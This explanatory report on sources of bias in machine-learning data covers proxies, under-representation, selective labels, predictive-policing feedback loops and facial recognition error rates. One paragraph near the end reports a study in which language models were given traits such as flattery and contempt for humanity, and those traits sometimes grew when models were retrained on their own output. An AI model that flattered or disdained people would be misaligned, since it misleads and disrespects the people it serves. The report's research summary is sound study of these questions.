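Instead of deleting the district, an employer who knows each applicant's group can get a better result by training the model on both group and district. The model will attribute the whole difference in past hiring to the group. To score new applicants, the employer enters the same group value for everyone, halfway between A and B. Applicants in both districts then score 45%, so the district no longer affects who gets a job. If the group is missing during training, the model attributes part of the group's effect to the district, and nobody can separate the two effects afterwards.

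Even measuring discrimination requires data on who belongs to the affected group. The Dutch student-grant agency, for instance, had no records of students' origins to use in checking its fraud profiling for bias. US lenders often lack data on race too, so they estimate it from surnames and addresses. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) warns that such estimates can hide real disparities or create false ones.

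Both errors occur in the district example if an auditor assumes that everyone in district 1 belongs to group A and everyone in district 2 to group B. The auditor would calculate a gap of 18 points in past hiring, when the actual gap was 30. The new model accepts everyone from district 1 and no one from district 2, so the auditor would report a gap of 100 points, when the actual gap is 60.

*Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves with counterexamples that equal treatment of the estimated groups doesn't guarantee equal treatment of the real ones either. An employer could accept 500 people from each district, which would look equal to this auditor, and still accept 700 from group A and 300 from group B.

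### Should developers use protected traits in training?

Without data on race or sex, developers cannot check whether a model treats groups differently or reliably separate a feature's relevance from its link to the group. Gichoya and colleagues recommend that medical imaging datasets include self-reported race where possible, so that others can test models for it. Google makes a similar argument in a policy paper that Cofone quotes, but it profits from data and so has an interest in fewer limits on collecting it.

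Including a protected trait in the training data does not by itself correct discrimination. In the district example, a model that simply used the group as one more feature produced the largest gap. People who provide such data also have to trust that nobody will misuse it, and the categories can be crude or incomplete. Gichoya and colleagues excluded Native American patients because there were too few, and Hispanic patients because hospitals recorded them inconsistently. Using the trait may also be unlawful in some settings, even to reduce discrimination.

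Withholding information can sometimes help too, particularly when decision-makers are prejudiced. Cofone imagines an industry that avoids hiring Latinos and identifies them by their names. If CVs gave only first initials and surnames, applicants with a Spanish first name and an English surname would escape discrimination and nobody else would be worse off, though applicants with Spanish surnames would gain nothing.

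These objections apply more strongly to using the trait to decide about individuals than to using it to build and check a model that never receives it afterwards. Sharma's method uses the group only during training, to learn an adjustment to a proxy, and then calculates that adjustment for each new person from their other features. In the Californian data, the racial category made up at most 29% of any education level. One version of the method lowered that maximum to 16% and kept about three quarters of the accuracy that deleting education would have lost. But the method treats each feature separately, so a model could still work out the group from several features together.

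## How much harm comes from leaving a group out of the data?

Recording race or sex helps little if a dataset contains hardly anyone from the group concerned. A group is under-represented when its share of the training data is smaller than its share of the people the system will judge. Under-representation is probably the most familiar explanation for discrimination by AI, and the obvious remedy is to collect more data. Experiments support this explanation for some tasks. For other tasks, researchers deleted an entire group from the training data and the model served that group about as well as before.

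### Why a small group can lose out

Training usually searches for the rule with the lowest average error. Each person counts equally, so a large group has more influence on the rule than a small one.

Suppose a clinic trains a model to detect a disease from the level of a blood marker, which is spread evenly from 0 to 100 in both groups. In group A, everyone with a level above 50 is ill. In group B, everyone with a level above 40 is ill. The clinic has data on 900 people from group A and 100 from group B, and the model has to use one cut-off for both groups.

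| Cut-off | Errors in group A | Errors in group B | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 45 | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| 40 | 90 | 0 | 90 |

The best cut-off on average is 50. The model is then wrong about only 1% of people, but it misses 10 of the 60 ill people in group B. Its true positive rate is 100% for group A and 83% for group B.

If the disease began at 50 in both groups, the clinic could leave group B out of the data and the model would still be right about everyone in it. Under-representation harms a group only if its pattern differs from the majority's, or if its cases are harder to learn from a few examples.

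Including equal numbers from each group would not solve the clinic's problem either. With 900 people from each group, every cut-off between 40 and 50 produces 90 errors in total, so the model's cut-off could still put all 90 errors in group B. The clinic needs a model that can use a separate cut-off for each group, and it needs enough people from group B to estimate that group's cut-off. With ten people chosen at random from group B, the estimate would typically be off by about five points, and with 100 people by about half a point.

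### Which errors more data can cure

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divided a group's average error into noise, model bias and variance. Noise is the error that even the best possible rule would make with the available features. If two patients have identical records and only one of them dies, no rule can be right about both. Model bias, in the statistical sense of "bias", is the error from a model being too rigid to fit the group's pattern, like the single cut-off in the clinic. Variance is the error that depends on which people happened to be in the training sample, since a model trained on different people would have made somewhat different predictions.

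The gap between two groups' error rates is the sum of the differences in these parts:

gap = | (noise A − noise B) + (model bias A − model bias B) + (variance A − variance B) |

When a prediction can only be right or wrong, the noise and variance terms are also weighted, because instability in a model sometimes turns a wrong prediction into a right one by chance.

More data of the same kind reduces variance. Reducing model bias requires a more flexible model, and reducing noise requires new features. Chen and colleagues proved that if noise differs between two groups, no model can have equal error rates for both unless the developer obtains more information or accepts worse predictions than the data allow.

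In practice it is hard to tell the three apart. Researchers can estimate variance by training the same kind of model on many different samples. But they define noise and model bias by comparison with the best possible rule, which they rarely know, so they often cannot measure either directly, as *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out. Chen and colleagues therefore plotted how each group's error fell as the number of training examples, n, grew. The curves usually follow this formula:

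error = αn^(−β) + δ

The first term shrinks as n grows, while δ stays the same. For example, if α is 1, β is 0.5 and δ is 0.05, the error is 15% with 100 examples and 6% with 10,000, but it never falls below 5%.

The researchers tried this on US census data, with a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. It missed 45% of the high-earning women and 39% of the high-earning men. Increasing the training data from 1,000 people to 10,000 cut the gap in missed high earners by 40%. From fitted curves, the researchers estimated that about four points of that gap would remain with unlimited data, and that the gap in false positives would stay at about eight points.

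Part of the remaining problem lay in the features. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of high-earning women but only 16% of high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest that "manager" may be too broad a category to predict women's pay well. If so, more detailed job descriptions would help more than adding people to the data.

In the second test, which predicted deaths among 25,879 intensive care patients from clinical notes, a group's size was a poor guide to its error rate. Hispanic patients had the lowest error rate, though they made up 3.4% of the sample and white patients made up 71%. The error rate was highest for patients recorded as "Other", who made up 14.8% of the sample.

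More data looked like a complete remedy in only one of the three tests. In that test, a model that predicted ratings from the text of book reviews made larger errors for female authors than for male authors, and the curves suggested that enough more reviews of women's books could eliminate the gap. Chen and colleagues treated the labels as correct in all three tests because historical bias in labels was outside the scope of their work.

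### Face recognition

The best-known evidence about under-representation comes from software that analyses faces. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that classify a face as male or female. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

Those figures are out of date, and they concern software that guesses a person's sex. Police use a different kind, which compares a photograph with those in a database and gives each pair of faces a similarity score. The user sets a threshold, and the software returns every face that scores above it. Lowering the threshold returns more correct matches but also more false ones.

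The US standards agency NIST tested many facial recognition algorithms in 2019. According to the campaign site Privacy SOS, NIST set each algorithm's threshold so that it wrongly matched a fixed share of white men, such as one in 10,000, and then measured the errors for everyone else. Most algorithms did worse on Black, Asian and Native American faces. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* stresses how rare the errors were. Some algorithms had false match rates for East African faces as much as 100 times the baseline, but on US police photographs only four of 116 algorithms exceeded 1% for any group. Both accounts can be true, because 100 times a baseline of one in 10,000 is 1%.

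Small error rates add up when police search a large database. British police run about 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test by the National Physical Laboratory (NPL). NPL (2025) tested the software on a dataset that the Metropolitan Police had assembled to study differences between groups. When the right person was in the database, the software returned them in over 99% of searches at the setting police use. The Home Office acknowledged that it was more likely to wrongly return people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances".

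A news report in the AI Incident Database gives figures for how often searches at a lower threshold returned a candidate when the person was not in the database being searched. The rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Among Black people, it was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women, a difference that a comparison by race alone would have hidden.

Raising the threshold reduces these differences, but searches then return fewer possible matches. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the problem in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold. They reversed the decision a month later, after forces complained of fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. This drop does not measure how many correct matches the police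 lost, because many of the missing candidates may have been the wrong people.

The Home Office has since bought a replacement. A second Home Office *Summary* (2025) states that the new algorithm can search accurately at settings with no significant variation between groups. But in November 2026 the police inspectorate reported that the algorithm it reviewed was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a blog post that draws on a Guardian report. Some investigators did not know that a match is only a lead and needs other evidence.

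Officers are supposed to check every match, but they do not always catch mistakes. Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* reports that Thames Valley Police arrested a man named Choudhury after a face match and later wrote to him that the arrest may have resulted from bias in the technology. The force denied racial profiling, arguing that officers had assessed the images themselves.

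Results for software that scans live video also depend on the threshold. According to ID Tech Wire, one product, NeoFace, was more likely to produce false positives for Black people at thresholds of 0.58 and below, but produced none for anyone at 0.64. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* reports that NPL found no statistically significant differences between groups for Corsight's Apollo 4 at thresholds of 55 and 63. The UK Parliament's research office, POST, counts only ten false alerts among the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 live alerts in 2024–25, which is too few to compare groups reliably.

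None of these results shows that under-representation in the training data caused the differences. *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), from the UK data protection regulator (ICO), lists the technology's design, its training data and the make-up of the watchlist as separate possible causes. The watchlist alone can produce a large gap. Suppose each comparison with a similar-looking stranger has a one in 100,000 chance of a false match. Someone with 1,000 similar-looking strangers on the watchlist has about a 1% chance of at least one false match, and someone with 5,000 has a chance of nearly 5%, even if the software compares every pair of faces equally well.

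### Men's and women's X-rays

To isolate the effect of under-representation, researchers have to change the training data. Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) did this in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, using 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. They trained models to recognise 14 diseases from sets with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the images from women. Every training set had the same total size, and the male and female images included equal numbers of cases of each disease. The team repeated the experiment 20 times with different random selections.

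Models trained only on X-rays of men were less reliable at ranking ill women above healthy women than models trained on women. Men were similarly affected when models were trained only on women. The drop in performance was significant even when a sex made up a quarter of the training images. The same pattern appeared in a second X-ray collection and with two other types of neural network.

A model trained on equal numbers of men and women did about as well on women as a model trained only on women, although it had seen half as many of them, and the same was true for men. Past a certain point, then, more images of one sex improved the model little, while the first images of the other sex improved it a lot. Larrazabal and colleagues attribute the losses in accuracy to structural differences between male and female images, as in the example of the clinic whose two groups need different cut-offs.

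### Removing people compared with mislabelling them

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* compared the effects of flipping a group's positive labels to negative and of removing the group. The study used eight pairings of a dataset and a protected trait, and deleted 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data. It trained ten models for each condition and again tested them on unaltered records. The table gives the equal opportunity gap in percentage points.

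| Data and protected trait | Original data | 80% of group removed | Whole group removed | 20% of positive labels flipped | All positive labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income (Adult), sex | 8 | 9 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| Census income (Adult), marital status | 36 | 37 | 29 | 43 | 63 |
| Reoffending, race | 17 | 16 | 16 | 21 | 15 |
| Local crime rates, race | 33 | 30 | 28 | 39 | 67 |
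| Census employment (Folktables), race | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| German loans, age | 7 | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 |
| Chest X-rays, sex | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
| Skin photographs, skin type | 9 | 11 | 11 | 16 | 28 |

Removing 80% of a group barely changed the gap in any dataset. One likely reason is that the number of people left matters more than their share. More than 1,500 women remained in the census income training set after the 80% cut, which is plenty for a simple model.

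Removing everyone in a group from the training data widened the gap significantly in only two cases, census income by sex and the chest X-rays. In the income data, the model's true positive rate for women fell from 53% to 41%, while the rate for men hardly changed. The harm depended on the type of model. With a random forest, which can fit more complicated patterns, the gap rose from 10 points to 30.

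Mislabelling records did far more damage per record than deleting them. Only 11% of the women in the income data earned more than $50,000, so flipping the labels of a fifth of these high earners changed about 2% of women's records. That widened the gap as much as deleting every woman from the training data.

For marital status, leaving the disadvantaged group out of the training data helped that group. The model identified 29% of unmarried high earners when its training data included unmarried people, and 37% when it didn't. About 45% of married people in the data had high incomes, compared with 7% of unmarried people. A model trained only on married people probably predicts high incomes more often, and so identifies more of the unmarried people who have them.

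In the employment data, the gap did not change however many people the researchers removed. The true positive rate for people who were not white fell from 79% to 78% when the model was trained without any of them. The features that predict employment, such as age and education, seem to work in much the same way for both groups, so the pattern learned from the majority also worked well enough for the minority.

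Flipped labels widened the gap between groups most where the proxies for group membership were strong. Weak proxies spread the harm to both groups, which can make the gap misleading. In the reoffending data, flipping all the positive labels of Black defendants slightly narrowed the gap, but the true positive rate fell from 68% to 7% for Black defendants and from 85% to 22% for white defendants. One type of model had no gap because it identified nobody in either group.

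### Why the two X-ray experiments can both be right

The two X-ray experiments, which used the same image collection and the same type of neural network, found effects in the same direction. In the later experiment, removing all the women from the training data lowered the true positive rate for women from 44% to 39% and widened the gap significantly. The papers' conclusions still seem to conflict, because Larrazabal and colleagues warned national regulators about sex imbalance, while *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* concludes that the field overemphasises under-representation.

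The experiments measured that loss differently. Larrazabal and colleagues compared differently trained models on the same sex, using AUC, which needs no cut-off. The later experiment compared the two sexes within one model, after a cut-off had turned the scores into decisions. A change that worsens performance for both sexes can lower AUC for women without widening the gap between women and men.

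The two experiments also changed the training data in different ways. Larrazabal and colleagues replaced women's images with men's, so the number of men's images rose as the number of women's fell. The later experiment removed women's images without replacing them, so men's images made up a larger share of the data but their number stayed the same.

The choice of measure mattered for the skin photographs too. Removing all the patients with very dark skin moved the equal opportunity gap by only two points, which was within the variation between runs. But balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates for people with and without the condition, went from one point higher for darker skin to three points lower, a statistically significant change.

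Most of the datasets where removing a group had little effect are tables of facts such as age, education and debts. A year of education is recorded the same way for everyone, but a tumour can look different on dark skin and a heart can look different in a woman's chest. So it is reasonable to worry more about under-representation in images than in tables, though the income data are an exception and two image collections are a small sample.

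### Limits of the removal experiments

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* calls its test data "unbiased", but this means only that they are random samples of the original datasets, which may already contain faults. For instance, software extracted the chest X-ray labels from radiologists' reports. If radiologists miss a disease more often in women, the test labels contain the same omissions. The experiment can therefore measure the effect of adding a fault, but not the harm from faults already in the data.

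Deleting people at random is also less harmful than most real under-representation, because a random fifth of the women in a dataset still includes young and old, rich and poor. A hospital's records are more likely to lack particular women, such as those who live far away or cannot afford to come, so a model has no examples of them to learn from.

Some of the results are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. In the German loan data, the original gap was seven points, with a standard deviation of 13 points across runs.

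There is also no common scale for comparing 80% removal with 20% mislabelling. Whether label bias does more harm in the world depends on how common and how severe each fault is, and these experiments measured neither. The researchers urge developers not to use the findings as an excuse to neglect inclusion.

### When to collect more data

A developer can check whether more data would help by training the model on data from increasing numbers of people in the group. If the model's error on the group is still falling, more examples are worth the expense. If it has levelled off, the developer should look at the features, the type of model and the labels instead.

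Adding people with faulty labels can be worse than leaving them out. When the researchers flipped a fifth of the disadvantaged group's positive labels, training with the group produced a wider gap than training without it in six of the eight pairings. The difference was clear only for marital status, where it was 13 points. In most of the other cases, it was smaller than the variation between runs.

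*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* recommends using scarce, carefully labelled records to test a model rather than to train it. Tests need more people than developers might expect. If a model's true positive rate for a group is 80%, the margin of error with n people who truly have the outcome is about

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / n)

With 25 group members who have the outcome, the margin of error is 16 percentage points either way, which could hide a serious disparity. Reducing it to five points takes about 250 such people. If only one in ten members of the group has the outcome, the developer needs accurate records for about 2,500 members.

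## How do past decisions distort the data that later systems learn from?

Some labels are missing because the outcome never happened. A bank that refuses someone a loan never finds out whether that person would have repaid it, and an employer never sees how a rejected candidate would have performed. So the records mainly cover people whom earlier decision-makers accepted, tested or searched. When a system trained on those records makes the next decisions, it also determines which new cases are recorded.

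### Outcomes that nobody observes

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*. One of their examples is bail, where a judge must release a defendant before the court can learn whether they will return.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering this problem while advising a company that made very small loans. The company wanted to know whether a model would choose borrowers better than its loan officers did. When the officers had approved someone the model would have refused, the company could use the repayment record to see which was right. It couldn't do this for people the officers had refused but the model would have approved, because they never received a loan.

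Missing outcomes can also hide discrimination. Suppose 400 people in each of two groups would repay a loan, and the bank approves 300 of them in group A and 150 in group B. The true positive rates, or the shares of good borrowers approved, are 75% and 37.5%. But the bank never learns which rejected applicants would have repaid, so the rate calculated from its records is 100% for both groups. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that the equal opportunity gap, the difference between the groups' true positive rates, is always zero when measured only among accepted people, whatever the real gap.

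Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a partial solution called contraction, which uses differences in leniency between human decision-makers. Researchers start with the most lenient decision-maker's cases, which have the most recorded outcomes. They have the model refuse more of these cases until it accepts the same share as a stricter decision-maker, then compare how often the cases each accepted turned out badly. The comparison is fair only if both people received similar cases, and it can't measure outcomes for applicants whom even the most lenient person refused.

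### Adjusting a model on the wrong population

A developer who finds a gap in such records may try to correct it. Hardt and colleagues proposed doing this by giving each group its own cut-off, chosen so that the true positive rates match. In *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) showed how this can fail when the records omit people whom past decision-makers refused.

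In a hypothetical example, applicants in two groups, A and B, have credit scores from 1 to 4, and each group has 100 good borrowers at each score. A past lender approved everyone in group A but only those with a 3 or 4 in group B. A new lender uses the resulting records to set a cut-off score for each group, aiming to approve half the good borrowers in each.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
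| Good borrowers on record | 400 | 200 |
| Lowest score approved, to accept half of those on record | 3 | 4 |
| Good borrowers approved among all applicants | 200 of 400 | 100 of 400 |
| Actual true positive rate | 50% | 25% |

The gap is zero in the records but 25 percentage points among all applicants. In this example, the adjustment created the unfairness, because a single cut-off of 3 would have treated the groups equally. That cut-off would have looked far too generous to group B in the records.

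Kallus and Zhou call the cause "disparate benefit of the doubt". The past lender approved even weak applicants from group A but only strong ones from group B, so the good borrowers on record from group B have unusually high scores. They prove that, under certain conditions on the score distribution, the unfairness that remains after the adjustment falls on the group that the earlier decisions disadvantaged.

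They also tested this on records of New York's stop-and-frisk policy, under which police stopped and searched pedestrians. They trained a model to predict who was carrying a weapon, then adjusted it so that it would target 11% of the innocent people stopped in each racial group. To estimate its effect on the whole city, they reweighted the records to match each precinct's racial makeup. The estimated rate stayed at 11% for white people but rose to 14% for Black people, 15% for Black Hispanic people and 20% for white Hispanic people.

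These estimates assume that people the police stopped resemble others of the same race and precinct in every other feature the model used. That is doubtful because those features included officers' reasons for suspicion, so the direction of the result is more believable than the exact percentages.

Reweighting can also repair the adjustment itself if a lender has kept the applications it refused. An approved borrower who had a one-in-four chance of approval then counts as four people. This requires that past decisions depended only on recorded features and everyone had some chance of approval. Reweighting can't help in the example above, because the past lender approved nobody in group B with a score of 1 or 2.

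### Two districts with equal crime

The problem can grow when a system's decisions keep adding to its own training data. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but past policing has left 60 recorded incidents in district 1 and 40 in district 2. The police have one patrol a day, which logs one incident wherever it goes. The table compares three ways of choosing the patrol's district. The last two rows show averages because those methods depend on chance.

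| | District 1 | District 2 | District 1's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records at the start | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| After 100 days, patrol goes to the district with more records | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| After 100 days, patrol follows the recorded shares at random | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| After 100 days, patrol follows a coin toss | 110 | 90 | 55% |

Under the first rule, nobody ever visits district 2, and the records seem to confirm that district 1 is the one with the crime. The second rule looks more reasonable, but it never corrects the original error. If district 1 has a of the n records, the patrol goes there with probability a/n. The expected share the next day is

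(a + a/n) / (n + 1) = a/n

which is the share it started with. The police collect more data every day, yet on average they come no closer to the truth. Only the coin toss, which ignores the records, gradually brings the share towards 50%.

### The Oakland simulation

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) looked for this effect in the drug crime records of Oakland, California. To measure drug use without relying on police data, they combined a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's residents. They estimated that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city. Drug arrests, however, were concentrated in two largely non-white, low-income areas, which had about 200 times as many as elsewhere.

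Lum and Isaac then took the algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sells predictions of where crime will occur, and ran it for every day of 2011. The algorithm uses only the type, place and time of past crimes. Black residents would have had extra patrols sent to their neighbourhoods at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was similar.

That disparity came from the existing records and did not require a feedback loop. To study the loop, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to its data. The algorithm's predictions for the targeted areas rose further and further above those for other areas. The direction of this result is convincing, but its size depends on the assumed 20%.

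### How small differences can grow

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) analysed the loop mathematically in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. In their model, an urn holds one ball for each recorded incident, coloured by district. Each day the police draw a ball, patrol its district and return the ball. If they find a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

When two districts have equal crime, each district's long-run share of patrols depends only on the starting balls in the urn and on luck. If the urn starts with 60 balls for the first district and 40 for the second, the first district's share would settle between about 50% and 70% in 95% of runs. When crime is unequal, the result is more extreme. If patrols find crime on 10% of visits to one district and 11% to the other, the second district eventually receives all the patrols, although it has only 52% of the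 crime.

This feedback loop can be very slow. If both districts started with 50 balls, the second would typically need on the order of a trillion recorded incidents to reach a 90% share. The loop runs much faster if the system discards old records, as PredPol does by training on a limited period. Ensign and colleagues simulated this by removing 1% of the balls each round, using drug-use estimates for two Oakland districts. One district had 56.7% of the estimated drug use, but over 1,000 days its share of the patrols moved towards 100%.

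Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because they enter the records regardless of where police patrol. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, the urn model's formula gives that district a long-run share of about 60%, only three percentage points too high. This assumes that residents everywhere report crime at the true rate.

Ensign and colleagues proposed a simple correction, which is to discard more of the incidents from places that police visit more often. If 60 of 100 patrols go to district 1 and 40 go to district 2, the police keep 40% of the new records from the first and 60% from the second:

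60 × 0.4 = 24 and 40 × 0.6 = 24

The new records show equal crime. In simulations with PredPol's algorithm, the corrected predictions varied noisily around the true ratio. The correction can't work if patrols never visit one district, or if officers are quicker to record an offence in one district than in the other.

### Evidence from real patrols

Critics objected that PredPol does not predict drug crime and relies on crimes the public reports rather than on arrests. Lum, who worked at the human rights data group HRDAG, replied in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data also included reports that had not led to an arrest. Lum and Isaac had chosen drug crime because a health survey offered an independent comparison. Lum also argued that reports can be biased, since some communities call the police more readily than others.

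*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) calls the earlier studies hypothetical and analyses a real experiment. Between 2011 and 2013, Los Angeles police officers in three divisions received daily maps of 20 small areas to patrol. Each map came from either an algorithm or a crime analyst, chosen at random. The algorithm predicted burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, which victims usually report themselves.

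The ethnic mix of people arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. Officers made about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's areas as in the analysts', but those areas also had more crime. Arrests per crime were similar in two divisions and lower in the third.

This is good evidence that the algorithm did not make arrests much more unequal than the analysts' maps did. It is weak evidence about feedback, because no division's trial lasted more than eight months, and the days using the algorithm and the days using the analysts' maps added to the same crime records. The analysts may also have had their own biases, and the study did not count stops or searches that ended without an arrest. Brantingham and Mohler were co-founders of PredPol, but they wrote that pessimism "may be warranted" if a system used arrests or crimes that police have discretion to pursue.

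Independent evidence is scarce because, as The Markup (2021) reported, the companies have not released their raw data. An investigation cited in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* found that PredPol disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods and largely avoided white ones. This finding confirms the unequal targeting in a deployed system, but a feedback loop is only one possible cause of it.

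The simulations probably overstate the effect for burglary, where most records begin with a victim's call. They are a better guide to drug possession, which police mostly discover by looking for it.

### Other kinds of feedback loop

When police patrols generate the evidence used to justify them, they create one kind of feedback loop. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 24 papers and distinguishes five types of loop by what the decision changes.

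| Type of loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who uses or applies to the system | Non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them |
| Individual | The people themselves | Recommended news articles shift a reader's opinions |
| Feature | The information on record about them | Repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score |
| Model | Which cases enter the training data | A bank sees repayments only from people it approved |
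| Outcome | The result that the system predicts | A high interest rate makes a borrower more likely to default |

One lender can cause all five distortions at once, and each needs a different remedy. Better records of approved loans, for instance, do not provide data on people who have stopped applying.

Feedback loops can correct errors as well as make matters worse. Pagan and colleagues simulated a website that at first underestimated one group's interest in a video. The site kept recording clicks, and the new data eventually removed the error. In another simulation, users left if the site did not recommend the video to them, and newcomers tended to belong to whichever group was larger. The group less interested in the video shrank from 504 of 1,000 users to 89.

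Because these effects build up over time, a single test before release can miss them. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) cites simulations in which corrections worked at first and then failed after many rounds of retraining.

### Models trained on model output

Language models can create a similar loop, because the text they produce ends up on the web and in later training data. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tested whether this loop strengthens the link between gender and occupation. They first trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 27,752 human-written biographies, with equal numbers from 28 occupations. In each of five further rounds, they had the model continue real biographies from their opening words, then trained it on the results.

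After each round, the researchers gave the model real biographies and asked it to choose between two related occupations, such as nurse and physician. For each occupation they calculated the equal opportunity gap between men and women, then averaged the squares of these gaps. This score rose from 13.2 to 19.4 over the five rounds, while accuracy fell from 80% to 77%. The gap score had already reached 15.8 after one round, when the model's result on a general knowledge test had barely changed, so a developer who watched only the general test would have missed the early increase.

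The pattern was less steady when the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples. The score rose to 18.8 after two rounds but was back at 13.5 by the fifth. By then accuracy had fallen to 72%, and the model did no better than guessing on the general knowledge test. The gap probably narrowed because the model had become worse, not because it had become fairer.

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) found much less amplification. The researchers gave models traits such as flattery, superstitious optimism or contempt for humanity, then trained each new model on its predecessor's output. The traits mostly persisted or faded. In training on free-form documents, only 12 of 270 trials showed amplification, defined as a rise of at least 15 points on a 100-point scale, and the text in those trials usually became less coherent.

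The exception was preference training, in which a model learns to favour some answers over others. Traits grew reliably when each round continued from the previous model and rewarded that model's own answers, but mostly did not grow when each round restarted from the original model.

The two studies measured different things. Roe and colleagues did not test for gaps between groups, and a change in how a model judges men's and women's biographies could be too small to alter its general tone. Proskurina and colleagues used one very small model and trained it only on professional biographies. Together, the studies suggest that training on model output can widen a gap between groups, but not that it usually does.

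### Random exploration and its cost

A decision-maker can break a loop of missing outcomes by sometimes acting against the system's advice, which is called exploration. Valdrighi and colleagues cite Kilbertus and colleagues (2020), who showed that a system learning only from the cases it accepts must include some randomness in its decisions to avoid making bias worse.

Exploration helps only if the analyst accounts for how often each option was tried. In the patrol example, suppose the police toss a coin on 20 of the 100 days and otherwise visit the district with more records. They would expect to visit district 1 on 90 days and district 2 on 10. The records would then be 150 and 50, which is still badly wrong. But the police would have logged one incident per visit in both districts, and that rate is the correct comparison.

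Suppose a bank loses as much on one default as it earns on four repaid loans, and its model gives each of 1,000 refused applicants a 50% chance of repaying. To test the model, the bank approves 50 of them at random. If the model is right, 25 repay and 25 default, and the bank loses as much as it would earn on 75 repaid loans (25 − 4 × 25 = −75). If 90% of the applicants would repay, the bank instead gains the profit from 25 repaid loans (45 − 4 × 5 = 25), and it could gain the profit from another 475 repaid loans by lending to the other 950 applicants.

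Valdrighi and colleagues compared lending policies in a simulation based on US credit scores. Each lender started with 1,000 units of money. One that sought only profit finished with about 1,625 and had an equal opportunity gap of 38 percentage points. Lenders using three existing fairness methods, which measured the gap only among approved borrowers, still had gaps of 30 to 41 points.

The researchers' own method estimated the missing outcomes and approved more applicants whose outcomes were uncertain to improve those estimates. It reduced the gap to three points but finished with 1,246 units, so its profit was about 60% lower. Those extra approvals may explain only part of the lower profit, because even a lender that knew every applicant's true outcome, and so had nothing to learn, finished with 1,157 units and a five-point gap.

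A milder version refused the least promising applicants and explored only among the rest. It finished with 1,326 units and a gap of five points. These figures come from a simple model where a credit score moves by one point after each loan, so a real bank's costs could be quite different.

Exploratory loans can harm borrowers as well as the bank, because those who default may end up with debts and a worse credit record. In policing, exploration could mean searching people whom nobody suspects. Valdrighi and colleagues accept that exploration may not be feasible where the consequences are serious, and suggest adapting their method to historical data. But historical data contain no outcomes for people whom every past decision-maker refused.

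## Does an unequal outcome show that the data were biased?

A model that accurately predicts men's and women's incomes reproduces the gap between them, so an unequal outcome doesn't by itself prove that the data were faulty. The US think tank Brookings tells companies that a disparity may be an artefact of the model, which better data or more detailed features might fix, or it may reflect inequality in the world. In the second case, changing the model's output is a value judgement rather than a technical repair.

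### Three explanations for one gap

Suppose medical records list 10% of group A and 20% of group B as having a lung disease. A model trained on these records will give group B an average score twice as high as group A's. At least three histories could have produced these records.

| Explanation | What happened | Rates that independent tests of a random sample would find |
|---|---|---|
| Mismeasurement | The disease affects 20% of both groups, but doctors miss half the cases in group A | 20% and 20% |
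| Real difference caused by past injustice | Segregation confined group B to districts near factories, and the smoke made people ill | 10% and 20% |
| Real difference with another cause | Group B is older on average | 10% and 20% |

Testing a random sample would expose mismeasurement, as in the earlier health service example. If that isn't possible, an auditor can check whether the gap shrinks for outcomes that depend less on the recorder's judgment, such as deaths rather than diagnoses.

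Comparing people of similar ages is an easy way to check whether age explains the gap between the groups. Suppose the disease affects 25% of older people and 5% of younger people in both groups. If a quarter of group A and three quarters of group B are older, the overall rate is 10% in group A and 20% in group B, even though there is no gap within either age band.

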